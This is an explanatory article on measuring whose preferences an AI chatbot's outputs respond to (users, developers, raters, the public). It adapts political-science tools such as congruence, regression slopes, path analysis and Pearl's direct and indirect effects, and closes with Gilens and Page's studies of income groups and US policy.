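# Measuring whose preferences an AI system's outputs track: direct, indirect and spurious responsiveness

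## What does it mean for an AI system's outputs to track someone's preferences?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt, and it is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people have preferences about what these systems write. A company may want its model to refuse requests that could get the company sued, while a customer wants a direct answer about a drug. A match between the replies and what one party wants does not by itself show that this party's preferences influenced them. The replies might follow the preferences of someone else who happens to want the same thing, or they might not follow anyone's preferences.

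Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments for decades. They ask whether citizens get the policies they want, and whether citizens get them *because* they want them. Their vocabulary and basic equation apply to AI with little change.

### Who has a stake, and where they touch the model

A *stakeholder* is a person or group with preferences about what an AI system does. A commercial language model usually has at least five: the developer, the businesses that build products on the model, the users, the paid raters who judge its answers during training, and the public.

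The developer has the most ways to influence an AI system's outputs. It chooses the training text, decides which behaviour the training rewards, and can add standing instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes at length the values and behaviour it intends in *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to make synthetic data and rank responses. According to Fortune (2026), the model also critiques and revises its own answers during training by written principles, so that the company does not rely on human feedback alone.

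Businesses that build on the model ("operators", in Anthropic's term) typically write instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank, for example, can tell it to discuss only banking. Users influence the model's answers through what they ask in the prompt, how they phrase it, and what they let slip about themselves. Raters compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind the raters preferred, so their judgements can affect conversations they never see.

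The public has no such control, but ordinary people wrote much of the text from which models learn, and they can put pressure on developers through laws, the press and their own spending. Developers also sometimes draw on public documents directly. The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution drew on the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, as Fortune notes, on Apple's terms of service.

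A point of contact gives a stakeholder an opportunity to affect the outputs, but it does not show how large the effect is. Anthropic states that the constitution "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour, and warns in the same preface that the behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Researchers are wary of such self-assessments from any organisation. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, a review of methods for studying lobbyists, points out that groups have reasons both to exaggerate their influence and to play it down. Asking people about influence yields their perceptions of it, so measuring a stakeholder's influence requires comparing their preferences with the outputs.

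### Cases, preferences and outputs

A *case* is one question or decision on which a researcher can make that comparison. In a study of how freely a chatbot should answer medical questions, each case could be a single request, such as asking for the maximum dose of a painkiller or how to splint a broken finger at home.

The *preference* is what the stakeholder wants in a given case. For a group of users, a survey might record the share who want the chatbot to answer in full. The *output* is what the system produces, in a form that allows comparison. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce an answer one time and a refusal the next. It is therefore sensible to repeat each request and record a rate, such as 80 full answers in 100 runs.

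Preferences are harder to identify than outputs. Americans support government spending on "welfare" much less than spending on "assistance to the poor", and many more of them would "not allow" a communist to make a speech than would "forbid" it. It is not obvious which wording captures what they want, or whether they have a single settled preference. People also slant their answers. Dür warns that interviews with political actors tend to uncover positions, which may be strategic, and leave the underlying preferences in doubt. A company's public account of how it wants its model to behave may be strategic too.

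### Agreement without influence

*Congruence* is agreement between a stakeholder's preferences and the system's outputs, whatever caused that agreement. For yes-or-no questions, it is the share of cases in which the two match. When both are measured on the same scale, congruence is greater when the distance between them is smaller.

If a chatbot answers yes to every one of 50 questions, and a group of users wants a yes on all 50, congruence is 100 percent. If the users then change their minds about 20 of the questions and the chatbot still answers yes to all 50, congruence drops to 60 percent. The users had no *influence* at either point. Influence is how far the outputs would change if the stakeholder's preferences changed, and here they would not change at all.

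Averages can also mislead when the stakeholder is a group. Suppose an output scores 5 on a permissiveness scale from 0 to 10. In group A, half the members want 0 and half want 10, so the average is 5. Everyone in group B wants 6. The output matches A's average but not B's, even though it is five points from what each member of A wants and only one point from what each member of B wants. A claim that a model "matches the public" on average can therefore be true even if hardly anyone got the answer they wanted.

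### The basic equation

*Responsiveness* is the degree to which outputs vary with a stakeholder's preferences across cases. The usual way to estimate it is to fit a straight line:

outcome = *a* + *b* × preference + error

The slope, *b*, is how many points the output rises for each extra point of preference. If *b* is 0.5, a request that 80 percent of users want answered in full will get a full answer 10 percentage points more often than one that 60 percent want answered in full. The intercept, *a*, is the predicted output when the preference is zero, meaning here that no user wants a full answer. The error term covers everything else that affects the output in a given case, such as the developer's rules and chance.

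Perfect congruence requires *a* to be 0, *b* to be 1, and the error to be 0. A slope *b* between 0 and 1 means the outputs follow the preferences too weakly, and a slope above 1 means they overshoot. So a system can respond strongly to its users and still disappoint them, as two imaginary chatbots show.

| | Users who want a full answer | Chatbot A answers in full | Chatbot B answers in full |
|---|---|---|---|
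| Request 1 | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Request 2 | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Request 3 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Average gap from users | | 20 points | about 7 points |
| Slope *b* | | 1 | 0 |
| Intercept *a* | | −20 | 80 |

Chatbot A rises point for point with its users' wishes, but it is 20 points too cautious throughout. Chatbot B does the same thing whatever they want, and it comes out far closer to them. Anyone who ranked the two by agreement would pick the one that ignores its users. (An intercept of −20 is an impossible rate of answering. None of the three requests comes anywhere near zero support, so *a* is an extrapolation, and with a slope of 1 it is better to read it as a constant tilt.)

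Before the users changed their minds, the chatbot that always says yes agreed with them in all 50 cases. Their preference was the same in every case, so a researcher could not fit a slope relating the chatbot's outputs to that preference. The full agreement therefore provided no evidence about responsiveness.

Even a solid estimate of *b* only describes how preferences and outputs move together. It doesn't establish whether the preferences caused the outputs to change, which is the question that matters for influence.

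### Nagel's account of power

The causal reading comes from an older argument about political power. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation between people and hoped to make the definition precise enough to rank United States senators by their power over foreign policy or taxation. He required the power holder to take some positive action and to have a demonstrable connection to whoever gave way.

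Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions. A powerful party often doesn't need to act, because others guess what it would do and adjust beforehand. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where the European Commission is likely to anticipate how the farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. An observer who counted lobbying visits might find few and conclude that the farmers were weak. A developer that tones down its model because it expects users to complain or a regulator to step in would fit the same pattern.

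In his 1975 book *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, Nagel replaced the actions in Dahl's definition of power with preferences. In the definition that Dür quotes, power or influence is "a causal relation" between what an actor wants to happen and what does happen. The causal link need not be visible. Nagel also proposed statistical models of such relations, and the equation above is the simplest of these. A fuller version has a separate term for each stakeholder, with one slope for the users and another for the developer.

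The slope relating outputs to users' preferences can reveal influence that nobody observed, but it doesn't show how that influence reached the system. A researcher may learn that outputs vary with users' preferences without knowing whether this happened through prompts, raters or a product manager's decisions.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that power doesn't require making a difference. A person can play a causal role without changing the result, and can even have a kind of power without playing any causal role. If five raters all prefer the same answer and four would have been enough, no single rater made a difference, but it would be odd to say that none of them contributed. On power without a causal role, Abizadeh observes that men in a patriarchal society can often satisfy their preferences in ways women cannot, sometimes through no intentional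 action of their own. The users who always wanted a yes may be in a similar position. Influence in Nagel's sense leaves out such advantages, but it is a definite quantity that an observer can at least try to estimate.

### Two questions that need different evidence

In a 2023 chapter on political inequality, the political scientist Larry Bartels distinguished congruence, which is whether people got what they wanted, from influence, which is whether their wanting it had any effect. He complained that scholars use "responsiveness", "congruence", "alignment" and "influence" almost interchangeably and end up talking past one another. In Martin Gilens's figures for the United States, income groups differ widely in apparent influence but only modestly in how often they got their way. Whether congruence or influence deserves more concern is a moral question, on which the philosopher Niko Kolodny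 sides with equal influence.

Bartels also noted that measuring influence, unlike measuring congruence, does not require preferences and outcomes to be on the same scale. Congruence requires a common scale because otherwise there is no distance between them to calculate. Suppose users state on a seven-point scale how cautious they would like a chatbot to be, and the researcher counts the warnings in each answer. There is no distance between "5 out of 7" and "three warnings". Rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 would permit the subtraction, but 0.6 on one might not mean the same as 0.6 on the other. The slope can still be interpreted as the number of extra warnings that go with each extra point of desired caution.

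Measuring influence doesn't require preferences and outputs to be on the same scale, which helps in work on language models, where the output is text and surveys seldom ask about it in matching units. However, a researcher who wants to know whether users or the developer have *more* influence must still put both sets of preferences on comparable scales, or the two slopes can't be compared. Influence is also harder to prove than congruence because, unlike congruence, it is a causal claim, and this added difficulty outweighs the advantage in measurement.

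### Why one case is not enough

A single case can't show whether a model's output depends on users' preferences. Suppose users wanted a full answer about painkillers and got one. Their wishes may have been decisive, but the developer may have wanted the same thing, or the model may answer everything. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what the model would have done if the users had wanted something else, which this case doesn't show.

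A group can also influence an outcome that remains far from what it wanted. Suppose a developer planned to refuse all questions of some kind, users wanted all of them answered, and after complaints the model answers 30 percent. The result is 70 points from what the users wanted, but they moved it by 30. Lobbying scholars know this problem well, because a group that loses may have prevented something worse. Dür describes a study of 15 European legislative proposals in which Schneider and Baltz addressed the problem by comparing the distance between a group's ideal and a ministry's opening position with the distance that remained at the end. In the chatbot example, the distance fell from 100 points to 70, a change of 30. The method works only if the group's wishes didn't affect the opening position, which is doubtful because whoever set that position may have anticipated the group's reaction.

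Studying many cases helps because preferences vary among them. If the outputs rise where users want more and fall where they want less, the system can't be a chatbot that always says yes. Many cases also make luck a poor explanation. A system that answered at random would match the users on one yes-or-no question half the time, but on ten in a row only about once in a thousand. Errors in judging individual cases may also cancel out, as Dür suggests, and many crude yes-or-no codings add up to a graded measure.

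The choice of cases still matters a good deal. Dür points out that a group that gets its way on only 20 percent of issues is not necessarily weak, because those may be precisely the issues it cares about. Other cases are missing from the data altogether, such as legislative proposals that lobbyists kill before they enter a database, or questions that users have stopped asking a chatbot because they expect a refusal.

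Dür rightly doubts that a large or random sample can exclude all rival explanations, though some researchers hope these will cancel out. More cases reduce chance errors, but not the bias from a factor that pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose users and the developer both dislike dangerous requests, and the model follows only the developer. Its outputs will correlate with the users' wishes over 1,000 cases just as they did over 50, and the larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of a misleading slope. An association across many cases may reflect direct responsiveness, indirect responsiveness through another party, or a spurious link without influence, and more cases of the same sort will not distinguish between these.

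## How do direct, indirect and spurious responsiveness differ?

A *causal diagram* is the easiest way to tell apart the possible explanations for an association. The researcher lists each factor that might matter and draws an arrow from one to another wherever a change in the first would change the second. Two factors can be associated without an arrow between them if they are connected through other factors.

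### Three diagrams

*Direct responsiveness* is a preference's influence on the output that does not pass through another stakeholder's preferences or choices. In the diagram, an arrow runs straight from the preference to the output. For example, a user who wants a short answer types "two sentences, please" and gets two sentences. If the user had wanted ten paragraphs, the request and the answer would both have been different, without anyone else having to agree.

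With *indirect responsiveness*, the public influences the output through the developer. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the public to the developer and another from the developer to the output. This makes the developer a *mediator*, a factor through which one thing affects another. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses, people complain, and the company retrains it to answer. The public's wishes made a difference, because the company would not have changed the model without the complaints, though it could also have ignored them.

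*Spurious responsiveness* is an association between preferences and outputs that the preferences did not cause. Typically a third factor, the *confounder*, affects both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example from the data that developers use to train models on human judgements. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, which produce answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like detailed answers. Users who like technical detail would therefore get more of it, but the model might give a layperson the same answer to the same question. Expertise affects both the question and the preference, and the preference itself may have no effect on the answer. If researchers assigned the questions at random, expertise would no longer determine who sees which answers.

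The terms come from *path analysis*, a statistical method that the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and sociologists later adopted. In *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis*, Alwin and Hauser (1975) separate the part of an association that reflects an effect from the part due to common or correlated causes, then divide the effect into direct and indirect parts.

Political scientists have asked similar questions about governments. Page (1994), in *Democratic Responsiveness?*, accepted that policy tends to correspond to public opinion, and asked how much of the relationship was causal rather than spurious, and how much of the causal part ran from opinion to policy rather than the reverse. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes had studied the indirect route earlier, combining a 1958 survey of voters in 116 congressional districts with interviews of the candidates and records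 of votes in Congress. Cnudde and McCrone (1966), in *The Linkage between Constituency Attitudes and Congressional Voting Behavior*, recount that Miller and Stokes found that on civil rights the voters' influence ran mainly through what the congressman *believed* his district wanted.

### A worked example

All three kinds can be present at once. Take a set of medical topics, each one a case, with four measurements per topic. *M* is the shared media environment, say how favourably the press covers frank advice on the topic. *P* is how much the public wants full answers, *D* is how full the developer wants them to be, and *Y* is how full the chatbot's answers are. Suppose that these equations describe how the world works:

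*P* = 0.6*M* + error

*D* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*M* + error

*Y* = 0.1*P* + 0.6*D* + 0.2*M* + error

Each number is the strength of one arrow. *M* and *P* both have a variance of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation. The three errors are independent of each other and of *M*. The arrow from the public directly to the output (0.1) could stand for what people put in their prompts, and the arrow from the media to the output (0.2) could stand for press articles in the training text.

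A researcher who knows none of this and regresses *Y* on *P* alone will get a slope of 0.628. This slope is the sum of the contributions from each route between *P* and *Y*, where each contribution is the product of the strengths along that route.

| Route | Calculation | Contribution | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public → output | 0.1 | 0.100 | Direct |
| Public → developer → output | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.300 | Indirect |
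| Public ← media → developer → output | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 | Spurious |
| Public ← media → output | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.120 | Spurious |
| Total | | 0.628 | |

The two spurious routes start by going backwards along the arrow from *M* to *P*. Where the public is keen, press coverage was probably favourable, and favourable coverage also raises *Y* by routes that don't pass through *P*. The backward step also has a coefficient of 0.6, because *M* and *P* have the same variance. Together the two routes contribute 0.228.

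If something unrelated to the media raised the public's preference by one unit, the output would rise by 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, which is the public's influence. Treating the slope of 0.628 as that influence would overstate it by 57 percent.

Cnudde and McCrone describe a simple check for an association that is *entirely* spurious. If the media explained the whole link between public and output, the correlation between public and output would equal the product of the media's correlations with each. In the example, the media's covariances with public and output are 0.6 and 0.62. Their product is 0.372, well short of the 0.628 covariance between public and output. Converting these covariances to correlations divides both sides by the same number, so the comparison still holds. Some of the association must therefore have another source. The difference of 0.256 isn't the size of the public's influence,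 though, and the check only works for a confounder the researcher has thought of and measured.

### What controlling for the developer removes

A natural next step is to control for the developer by adding *D* to the regression, which compares topics on which the developer's preference is the same. If the public's coefficient then shrinks, that does not by itself show that the public never mattered much. The table shows the coefficients each regression would give with enough cases. The third row assumes that *D* also has a variance of 1.

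| Factors in the regression of *Y* | Coefficient on *P* | What the coefficient contains |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.628 | Direct, indirect and spurious |
| *P* and *M* | 0.400 | Direct and indirect |
| *P* and *D* | 0.171 | Direct and some of the spurious |
| *P*, *D* and *M* | 0.100 | Direct |

Controlling for the developer's preference, *D*, removes the whole indirect part, 0.30, because that influence works by changing *D*, which the regression holds fixed. It also removes 0.157 of the spurious 0.228. Of this, 0.108 came from the media's influence through the developer, which is blocked for the same reason. The other 0.049 disappears because a keen public is a weaker sign of favourable coverage among topics with the same *D* than across all topics. If *D* is the same on two topics but the public is keener on the first, something else must have lowered the developer's preference on the first,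 and less favourable coverage is a likely cause. The slope of *M* on *P* therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.357, which reduces the remaining spurious part from 0.120 to 0.071.

This side effect can be large enough to hide the direct part as well. The developer's error term has a variance of 0.48 in the table. If that variance falls to about 0.061, so that the developer follows the public and the press closely, the coefficient on *P* in the third regression drops to zero, even though the public's influence is still 0.40. If the variance falls further, the coefficient turns negative, although every arrow in the diagram is positive.

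Even in the last row, where nothing spurious is left, the coefficient is only a quarter of the public's influence. A small coefficient after controls is therefore weak evidence that a group lacks influence, unless the researcher can show that the controls are not mediators. Fiorina, in *Constituency influence*, made a related point about studies of voting in legislatures. He used a simple model to generate artificial data that in theory represented only the influence of constituents, and the usual analysis failed to detect that influence.

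Alwin and Hauser recommend a sequence of regressions instead. The researcher starts with the factor of interest and whatever comes before it in the causal order, then adds the mediators. In the example, the first regression includes *P* and *M* and gives the total effect, 0.40. The second adds *D* and gives the direct effect, 0.10, so the indirect effect is 0.30. One quarter of the total effect is therefore direct, and this share doesn't depend on the units used to measure preferences or outputs.

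A slope near zero can be misleading too, even without controls. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots, so its direct and indirect effects can offset each other. A chatbot could show the same pattern if it followed users' wishes for frank answers while its developer, alarmed by those wishes, tightened the chatbot's rules.

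### Effects that do not add up

Multiplying the effects along each route works because the equations are linear, but many rules in a deployed system are not. For example, a developer may either allow a kind of answer or block it, and a user's wishes may matter only if the developer allows it.

Pearl defined direct and indirect effects without assuming linear relationships. Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are two levels of the public's preference, such as "doesn't want full answers" and "wants them". *Y*(*p*₁) is the output that would result if something set the public's preference to *p*₁, and *D*(*p*₁) is the preference the developer would then have. *Y*(*p*₁, *D*(*p*₀)) is the output if the public's preference were *p*₁ but the developer had the preference it would have had at *p*₀. E is the average over cases.

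Total effect = E[*Y*(*p*₁)] − E[*Y*(*p*₀)]

Natural direct effect = E[*Y*(*p*₁, *D*(*p*₀))] − E[*Y*(*p*₀)]

Natural indirect effect = E[*Y*(*p*₀, *D*(*p*₁))] − E[*Y*(*p*₀)]

The natural direct effect is how much the output would change if the public's preference changed but the developer did not react. The natural indirect effect is how much the output would change if the public's preference stayed at *p*₀ but the developer reacted as if it had changed. Pearl notes that before this definition, researchers could isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator constant, but they could not isolate an indirect effect in the same way because the direct path has no intermediate variable to hold constant. In the media example, a one-unit rise in *P* has a natural direct effect of 0.10 and a natural indirect effect of 0.30, which sum to the total effect.

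There is also a *controlled* direct effect, in which the researcher fixes the developer's preference at some chosen value *d*:

Controlled direct effect at *d* = E[*Y*(*p*₁, *d*)] − E[*Y*(*p*₀, *d*)]

In a linear model, the direct effect is the same whatever value the researcher holds the mediator at. In other models, the choice can matter a great deal. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its usual level of zero, but it does have one if the doctor prescribes aspirin regardless.

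Now suppose that a chatbot writes violent fiction only if users want it *and* the developer has unlocked it, and that the developer unlocks it only if users want it. When users come to want it, the output goes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because the chatbot writes no violent fiction if the developer keeps it locked. The natural indirect effect is also 0, because unlocking it for users who don't want it produces no violent fiction. Users therefore influence the output, but neither the direct nor the indirect effect measures that influence.

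Pearl's general formula accounts for this by using the indirect effect of the reverse change, from *p*₁ back to *p*₀:

Total effect (*p*₀ to *p*₁) = natural direct effect (*p*₀ to *p*₁) − natural indirect effect (*p*₁ to *p*₀)

If the users still want violent fiction but the developer goes back to "locked", the output falls from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Subtracting this from the direct effect of 0 gives the total effect, 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, the reverse change has an effect of the same size and opposite sign, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. When two stakeholders must both say yes, there is no single correct percentage for how much of the influence was indirect.

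### Splitting an observed gap into three

Pearl's total effect is entirely causal, so it leaves out the spurious part of the observed association. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, include it because they studied discrimination and wanted to explain the whole observed difference in, say, hiring rates between two religious groups. Their standard diagram contains an attribute, an outcome, a mediator, and a confounder with arrows to the other three. It is the same as the diagram of the worked example if the attribute is the public's preference, the mediator is the developer, and the confounder is the media.

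Suppose a chatbot answers in full 80 percent of the time on topics where most people want full answers (*p*₁), and 20 percent of the time on topics where most people don't (*p*₀). Let *Y* = 1 mean a full answer, Pr mean probability, and the vertical bar mean "among the topics where". The observed gap is then Pr(*Y* = 1 | *p*₁) − Pr(*Y* = 1 | *p*₀), or 60 percentage points. The method divides this gap into three steps using two imagined situations, whose percentages are invented.

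| Situation | Full answers |
|---|---|
| Topics where people don't want full answers, as they are | 20% |
| Topics where people do, had they not wanted them | 35% |
| The same, but with the developer's actual preference restored | 65% |
| Topics where people do want full answers, as they are | 80% |

Spurious effect = Pr(*Y*(*p*₀) = 1 | *p*₁) − Pr(*Y* = 1 | *p*₀) = 35 − 20 = 15 points

The public's preference is the same in both terms, so it can't produce the difference between them. The two sets of topics must differ in some other way, such as their press coverage.

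Indirect effect = Pr(*Y*(*p*₀, *D*(*p*₁)) = 1 | *p*₁) − Pr(*Y*(*p*₀) = 1 | *p*₁) = 65 − 35 = 30 points

Only the developer has moved. The last step restores the public's own preference and adds the direct part, 80 − 65 = 15 points. Zhang and Bareinboim define this one for the reverse change, from *p*₁ to *p*₀, which makes it −15, and so their formula subtracts it:

Observed gap = spurious effect + indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change = 15 + 30 − (−15) = 60 points

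They prove that the formula holds whatever form the equations take. In linear models it reduces to a sum. For the media example, their linear version gives 0.10 direct, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 indirect and 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.228 spurious, the same split as before. Measuring the parts from real data requires further assumptions, above all about unrecorded confounders.

In one of their examples, religion has no influence on hiring. A company in an imaginary society hires only on education, which makes people there less religious, so its hires differ sharply by religion. Religious applicants also tend to live near places of worship, but the company ignores both religion and address. In a simulation with 5,000 samples, the new measures put the direct and indirect effects at zero and attributed the whole gap to the spurious route. In another simulation, the gap between the groups was only 0.009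 because the direct and indirect effects, each around 0.8 in size, cancelled out.

### Two groups that happen to agree

Suppose users' preferences and the developer's preferences each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The model follows only the developer, so its output is *Y* = 0.6*D* + error, where *D* is the developer's preferences. Regressing the output on the users' preferences gives a slope of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Adding the developer's preferences to the regression reduces the users' coefficient to zero.

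Whether the users had any influence, despite appearing to have none, depends on why their views agree with the developer's. If the developer formed its views by listening to users, the whole 0.48 is indirect responsiveness. If users picked up their views from the developer, or both got them from the press, it is all spurious. The correlations are identical in all these cases, so no regression on these three measurements can distinguish them. The researcher needs other evidence about which views influenced which, for example that the users held theirs before the company existed.

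Path analysts call a correlation between causes "unanalyzed" when their model doesn't explain it. Columbia Public Health's teaching page *Path Analysis* lists such associations alongside direct, indirect and spurious ones. The label is appropriate until somebody finds out where the agreement comes from.

Across a dozen topics, two groups can agree by coincidence. If the model follows one and ignores the other, its outputs will still correlate with the ignored group's preferences, and that correlation is spurious even though there is no confounder. The ignored group still gets what it wants, which the political theorist Brian Barry would have called luck rather than power. If the two groups agree on every case, it is impossible to tell from the data which one the model follows.

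### A system that shapes the preferences it later matches

Users of a chatbot that has always written long answers with headings may come to expect them, and a later survey would find that users want what the chatbot does. The outputs would then have shaped the preferences rather than the other way around, a reversal that Page worried about in the case of governments.

A causal diagram of this kind can't contain loops, so the researcher has to assign each variable to a point in time. Let *Y*₁ be this year's output, *P*₂ the users' preference next year and *Y*₃ the output the year after that, each with a variance of 1. Suppose habit is strong, so that *P*₂ = 0.7*Y*₁ + error, and the model changes little from one version to the next, so that *Y*₃ = 0.8*Y*₁ + 0.1*P*₂ + error. The slope of *Y*₃ on *P*₂ is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66, but only 0.1 of this is the preference's influence on the output.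 The other 0.56 is due to confounding, because the earlier output affects both the later preference and the later output.

Getting the dates right isn't sufficient to show responsiveness, because a preference can come before a matching output without influencing it. For example, a company could spend a year advertising a chattier assistant and then release the one it had planned all along. Public preferences would change before the outputs did. The developer is the confounder here because it influences both, so it is right to control for its plans. In the media example, however, the same control removed most of the influence that the researcher was looking for.

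The 0.1 still counts, however, because influence depends on what a preference affects, regardless of how people came to have it. If the company retrains its model on users' ratings and would have built something different had they rated differently, their preferences have influence, even though the product shaped those preferences.

### A developer with the wrong idea of what users want

Developers respond to what they believe users want, much as the congressmen in the 1958 study responded to what they believed their districts wanted. The diagram should show these beliefs as a separate step between the users and the developer's decision, because many errors can arise there.

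A company's belief about what users want can be biased and still transmit their influence. If the company always overestimates how much caution users want, but its estimate rises and falls with what they actually want, it will build something like the earlier Chatbot A, which was too cautious on every request but still followed its users' preferences point for point.

Suppose instead that the company gets its idea of what users want from newspapers, which also shape what users think. Its outputs will tend to match users' preferences, but those preferences don't influence the company's beliefs about them. If users changed their minds while the coverage stayed the same, the outputs would not change. This is therefore spurious responsiveness, even though the managers may sincerely say that they are giving people what they ask for.

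Formal feedback can also fail to show what people value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that raters choose. The paper divides recorded choices into four types. Genuine preferences provide the strongest information about what raters value, and preferences constructed on the spot provide some. Choices by people who have no view on the matter provide none. The fourth type reflects faults in how the developer asked. Signs of a genuine preference include giving the same answer later, giving it under an equivalent wording, and acting in line with it.

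A developer that takes all four types at face value will have a model that responds strongly to the raters' recorded choices. The model responds to what raters want only to the extent that those choices would have changed if the raters had wanted something else. A rater who clicks the left-hand answer out of boredom affects the model, but the click doesn't express a preference about how the model should behave.

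### Where direct ends and indirect begins

In the media example, 0.10 of the public's influence was direct. A closer look might show that this part passes through the paid raters, who share some of the public's tastes. Suppose a one-unit rise in the public's preference raises the raters' preference by 0.5, and each one-unit rise in the raters' preference raises the output by 0.2. The effect through the raters is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so adding them to the diagram reduces the direct part to zero and raises the indirect part to 0.40. An analyst who left out both the raters and the developer would have called the whole 0.40 direct, even though the chatbot is the same in each case.

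Alwin and Hauser acknowledged that an effect they call direct may always turn out to pass through some further factor. They wrote that the distinction between direct and indirect effects "relates to a specific causal model". *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups*, a paper on the statistics of treatment effects, likewise holds that the two terms have no meaning until the researcher specifies the intermediary.

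The definition of direct responsiveness counts only other stakeholders as intermediaries. If it counted every step between a wish and an output, no responsiveness would be direct, because there is always at least a prompt and a lot of computation in between. A user's own prompt is a mediator in the statistical sense, but it belongs to the user, so influence through it is direct. The raters are people with preferences of their own, so influence through them is indirect. Software that scores answers during training is harder to classify. It has no stake in the result, but somebody chose what it should reward, and if the public's wishes affected that choice, the public's influence passed through whoever made it.

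Researchers who report that a model is "directly responsive" to its users should therefore name the intermediaries they considered. The boundary between influence and spurious association does not depend on which intermediaries they include. Adding a mediator to a correct diagram moves influence from the direct column to the indirect one and leaves the total at 0.40. Omitting the media from the diagram would put the total at 0.628, which is wrong.

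## How have political scientists estimated whose preferences shape policy?

Political scientists have fitted the kind of equation used in the earlier examples to real laws. In the best-known attempt, Martin Gilens asked whether policy in the United States follows the preferences of poor, middle-income or affluent Americans, and concluded that only the preferences of the affluent seem to influence it. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalysed Gilens's data and argued that they can't support this conclusion. The groups' influence is hard to separate because they mostly want the same things, as an AI developer and its users may too.

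### Gilens's 1,779 policies

Gilens gathered survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on 1,779 proposed policy changes, such as giving the president a line-item veto or building a fence along the whole Mexican border. For each question, he fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. He then checked whether each change became law within four years.

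Gilens called people at the 90th percentile of income "affluent", but they are much less wealthy than billionaires. In 2022, a household at that percentile had an income of about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

When Gilens analyzed each income group separately, policies with more support from that group were more likely to be adopted. For each one-unit increase in the log-odds of support, the log-odds of adoption rose by 0.31 for the 10th income percentile and 0.49 for the 90th. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50 percent and about 1.4 at 80 percent.

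Gilens thought these figures understated the inequality. Support among the poor is correlated with support among the affluent at 0.84 across the policies, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still appear to respond to the poor. He therefore kept only the policies with a *preference gap*, the difference between two groups' levels of support, of more than 10 percentage points, and estimated each group's slope separately for those policies.

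| Groups compared | Policies left | Slope for the lower-income group | Slope for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 723 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 50th and 90th percentiles | 322 | −0.01 | 0.47 |

According to the coefficients in the first row, a policy that 20 percent of the affluent support has a 20 percent chance of adoption, and one that 80 percent of them support has a 47 percent chance. The same rise in support among the poor increases the chance from 34 to 35 percent. Gilens concluded that when the groups disagree, policy reflects the preferences of the affluent to a fair degree but is "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens".

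### Adding interest groups

In 2014 Gilens joined Benjamin Page, who twenty years earlier had asked how much of the link between opinion and policy was causal. They went back to all 1,779 policies and put the preferences of people at the median income, the affluent and organised interest groups into one equation. For the interest groups, they used the positions of 43 prominent organisations. These included mass-membership groups, such as unions, the retirees' association AARP and the National Rifle Association, and business groups, such as the Chamber of Commerce and the American Bankers Association.

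Enns replicated Gilens and Page's main model almost exactly. The coefficients were 0.03 for the median, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.55 for interest groups, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.08. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens have little or no influence of their own, although they often get what they want because the affluent want it too.

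Page and Gilens later suspected that the influence they had found belonged largely to the multimillionaires among the affluent. Their surveys include too few very wealthy people to test this, and Enns shows that the affluent are a poor stand-in for the very wealthy. In a survey of very wealthy people in the Chicago area, their preferences on 66 questions had a correlation of only 0.67 with those of the general public. In Gilens's data, the preferences of the affluent have a correlation of 0.94 with those of the median. If both figures hold for the same set of policies, the correlation between the affluent and the very wealthy can be at most about 0.88, so the affluent resemble the median more than the very wealthy.

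### Why correlated preferences are the main obstacle

A regression can separate two groups' slopes only by using variation in preferences that the groups don't share. If the groups' preferences have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be with uncorrelated preferences. The standard error grows by the square root of that factor.

| Pair of stakeholders | *r* | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
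|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and high incomes | 0.94 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Men and women | 0.93 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Low and high incomes | 0.84 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| The very wealthy and the general public | 0.67 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Business groups and the general public | −0.07 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Because the preferences of middle- and high-income people are correlated, the 1,779 policies provide about as much information for separating the two groups' influence as 207 would if their preferences were unrelated. Gilens would have needed more than 15,000 policies to make up for the correlation. Business groups are much easier to study because their preferences are almost unrelated to the public's.

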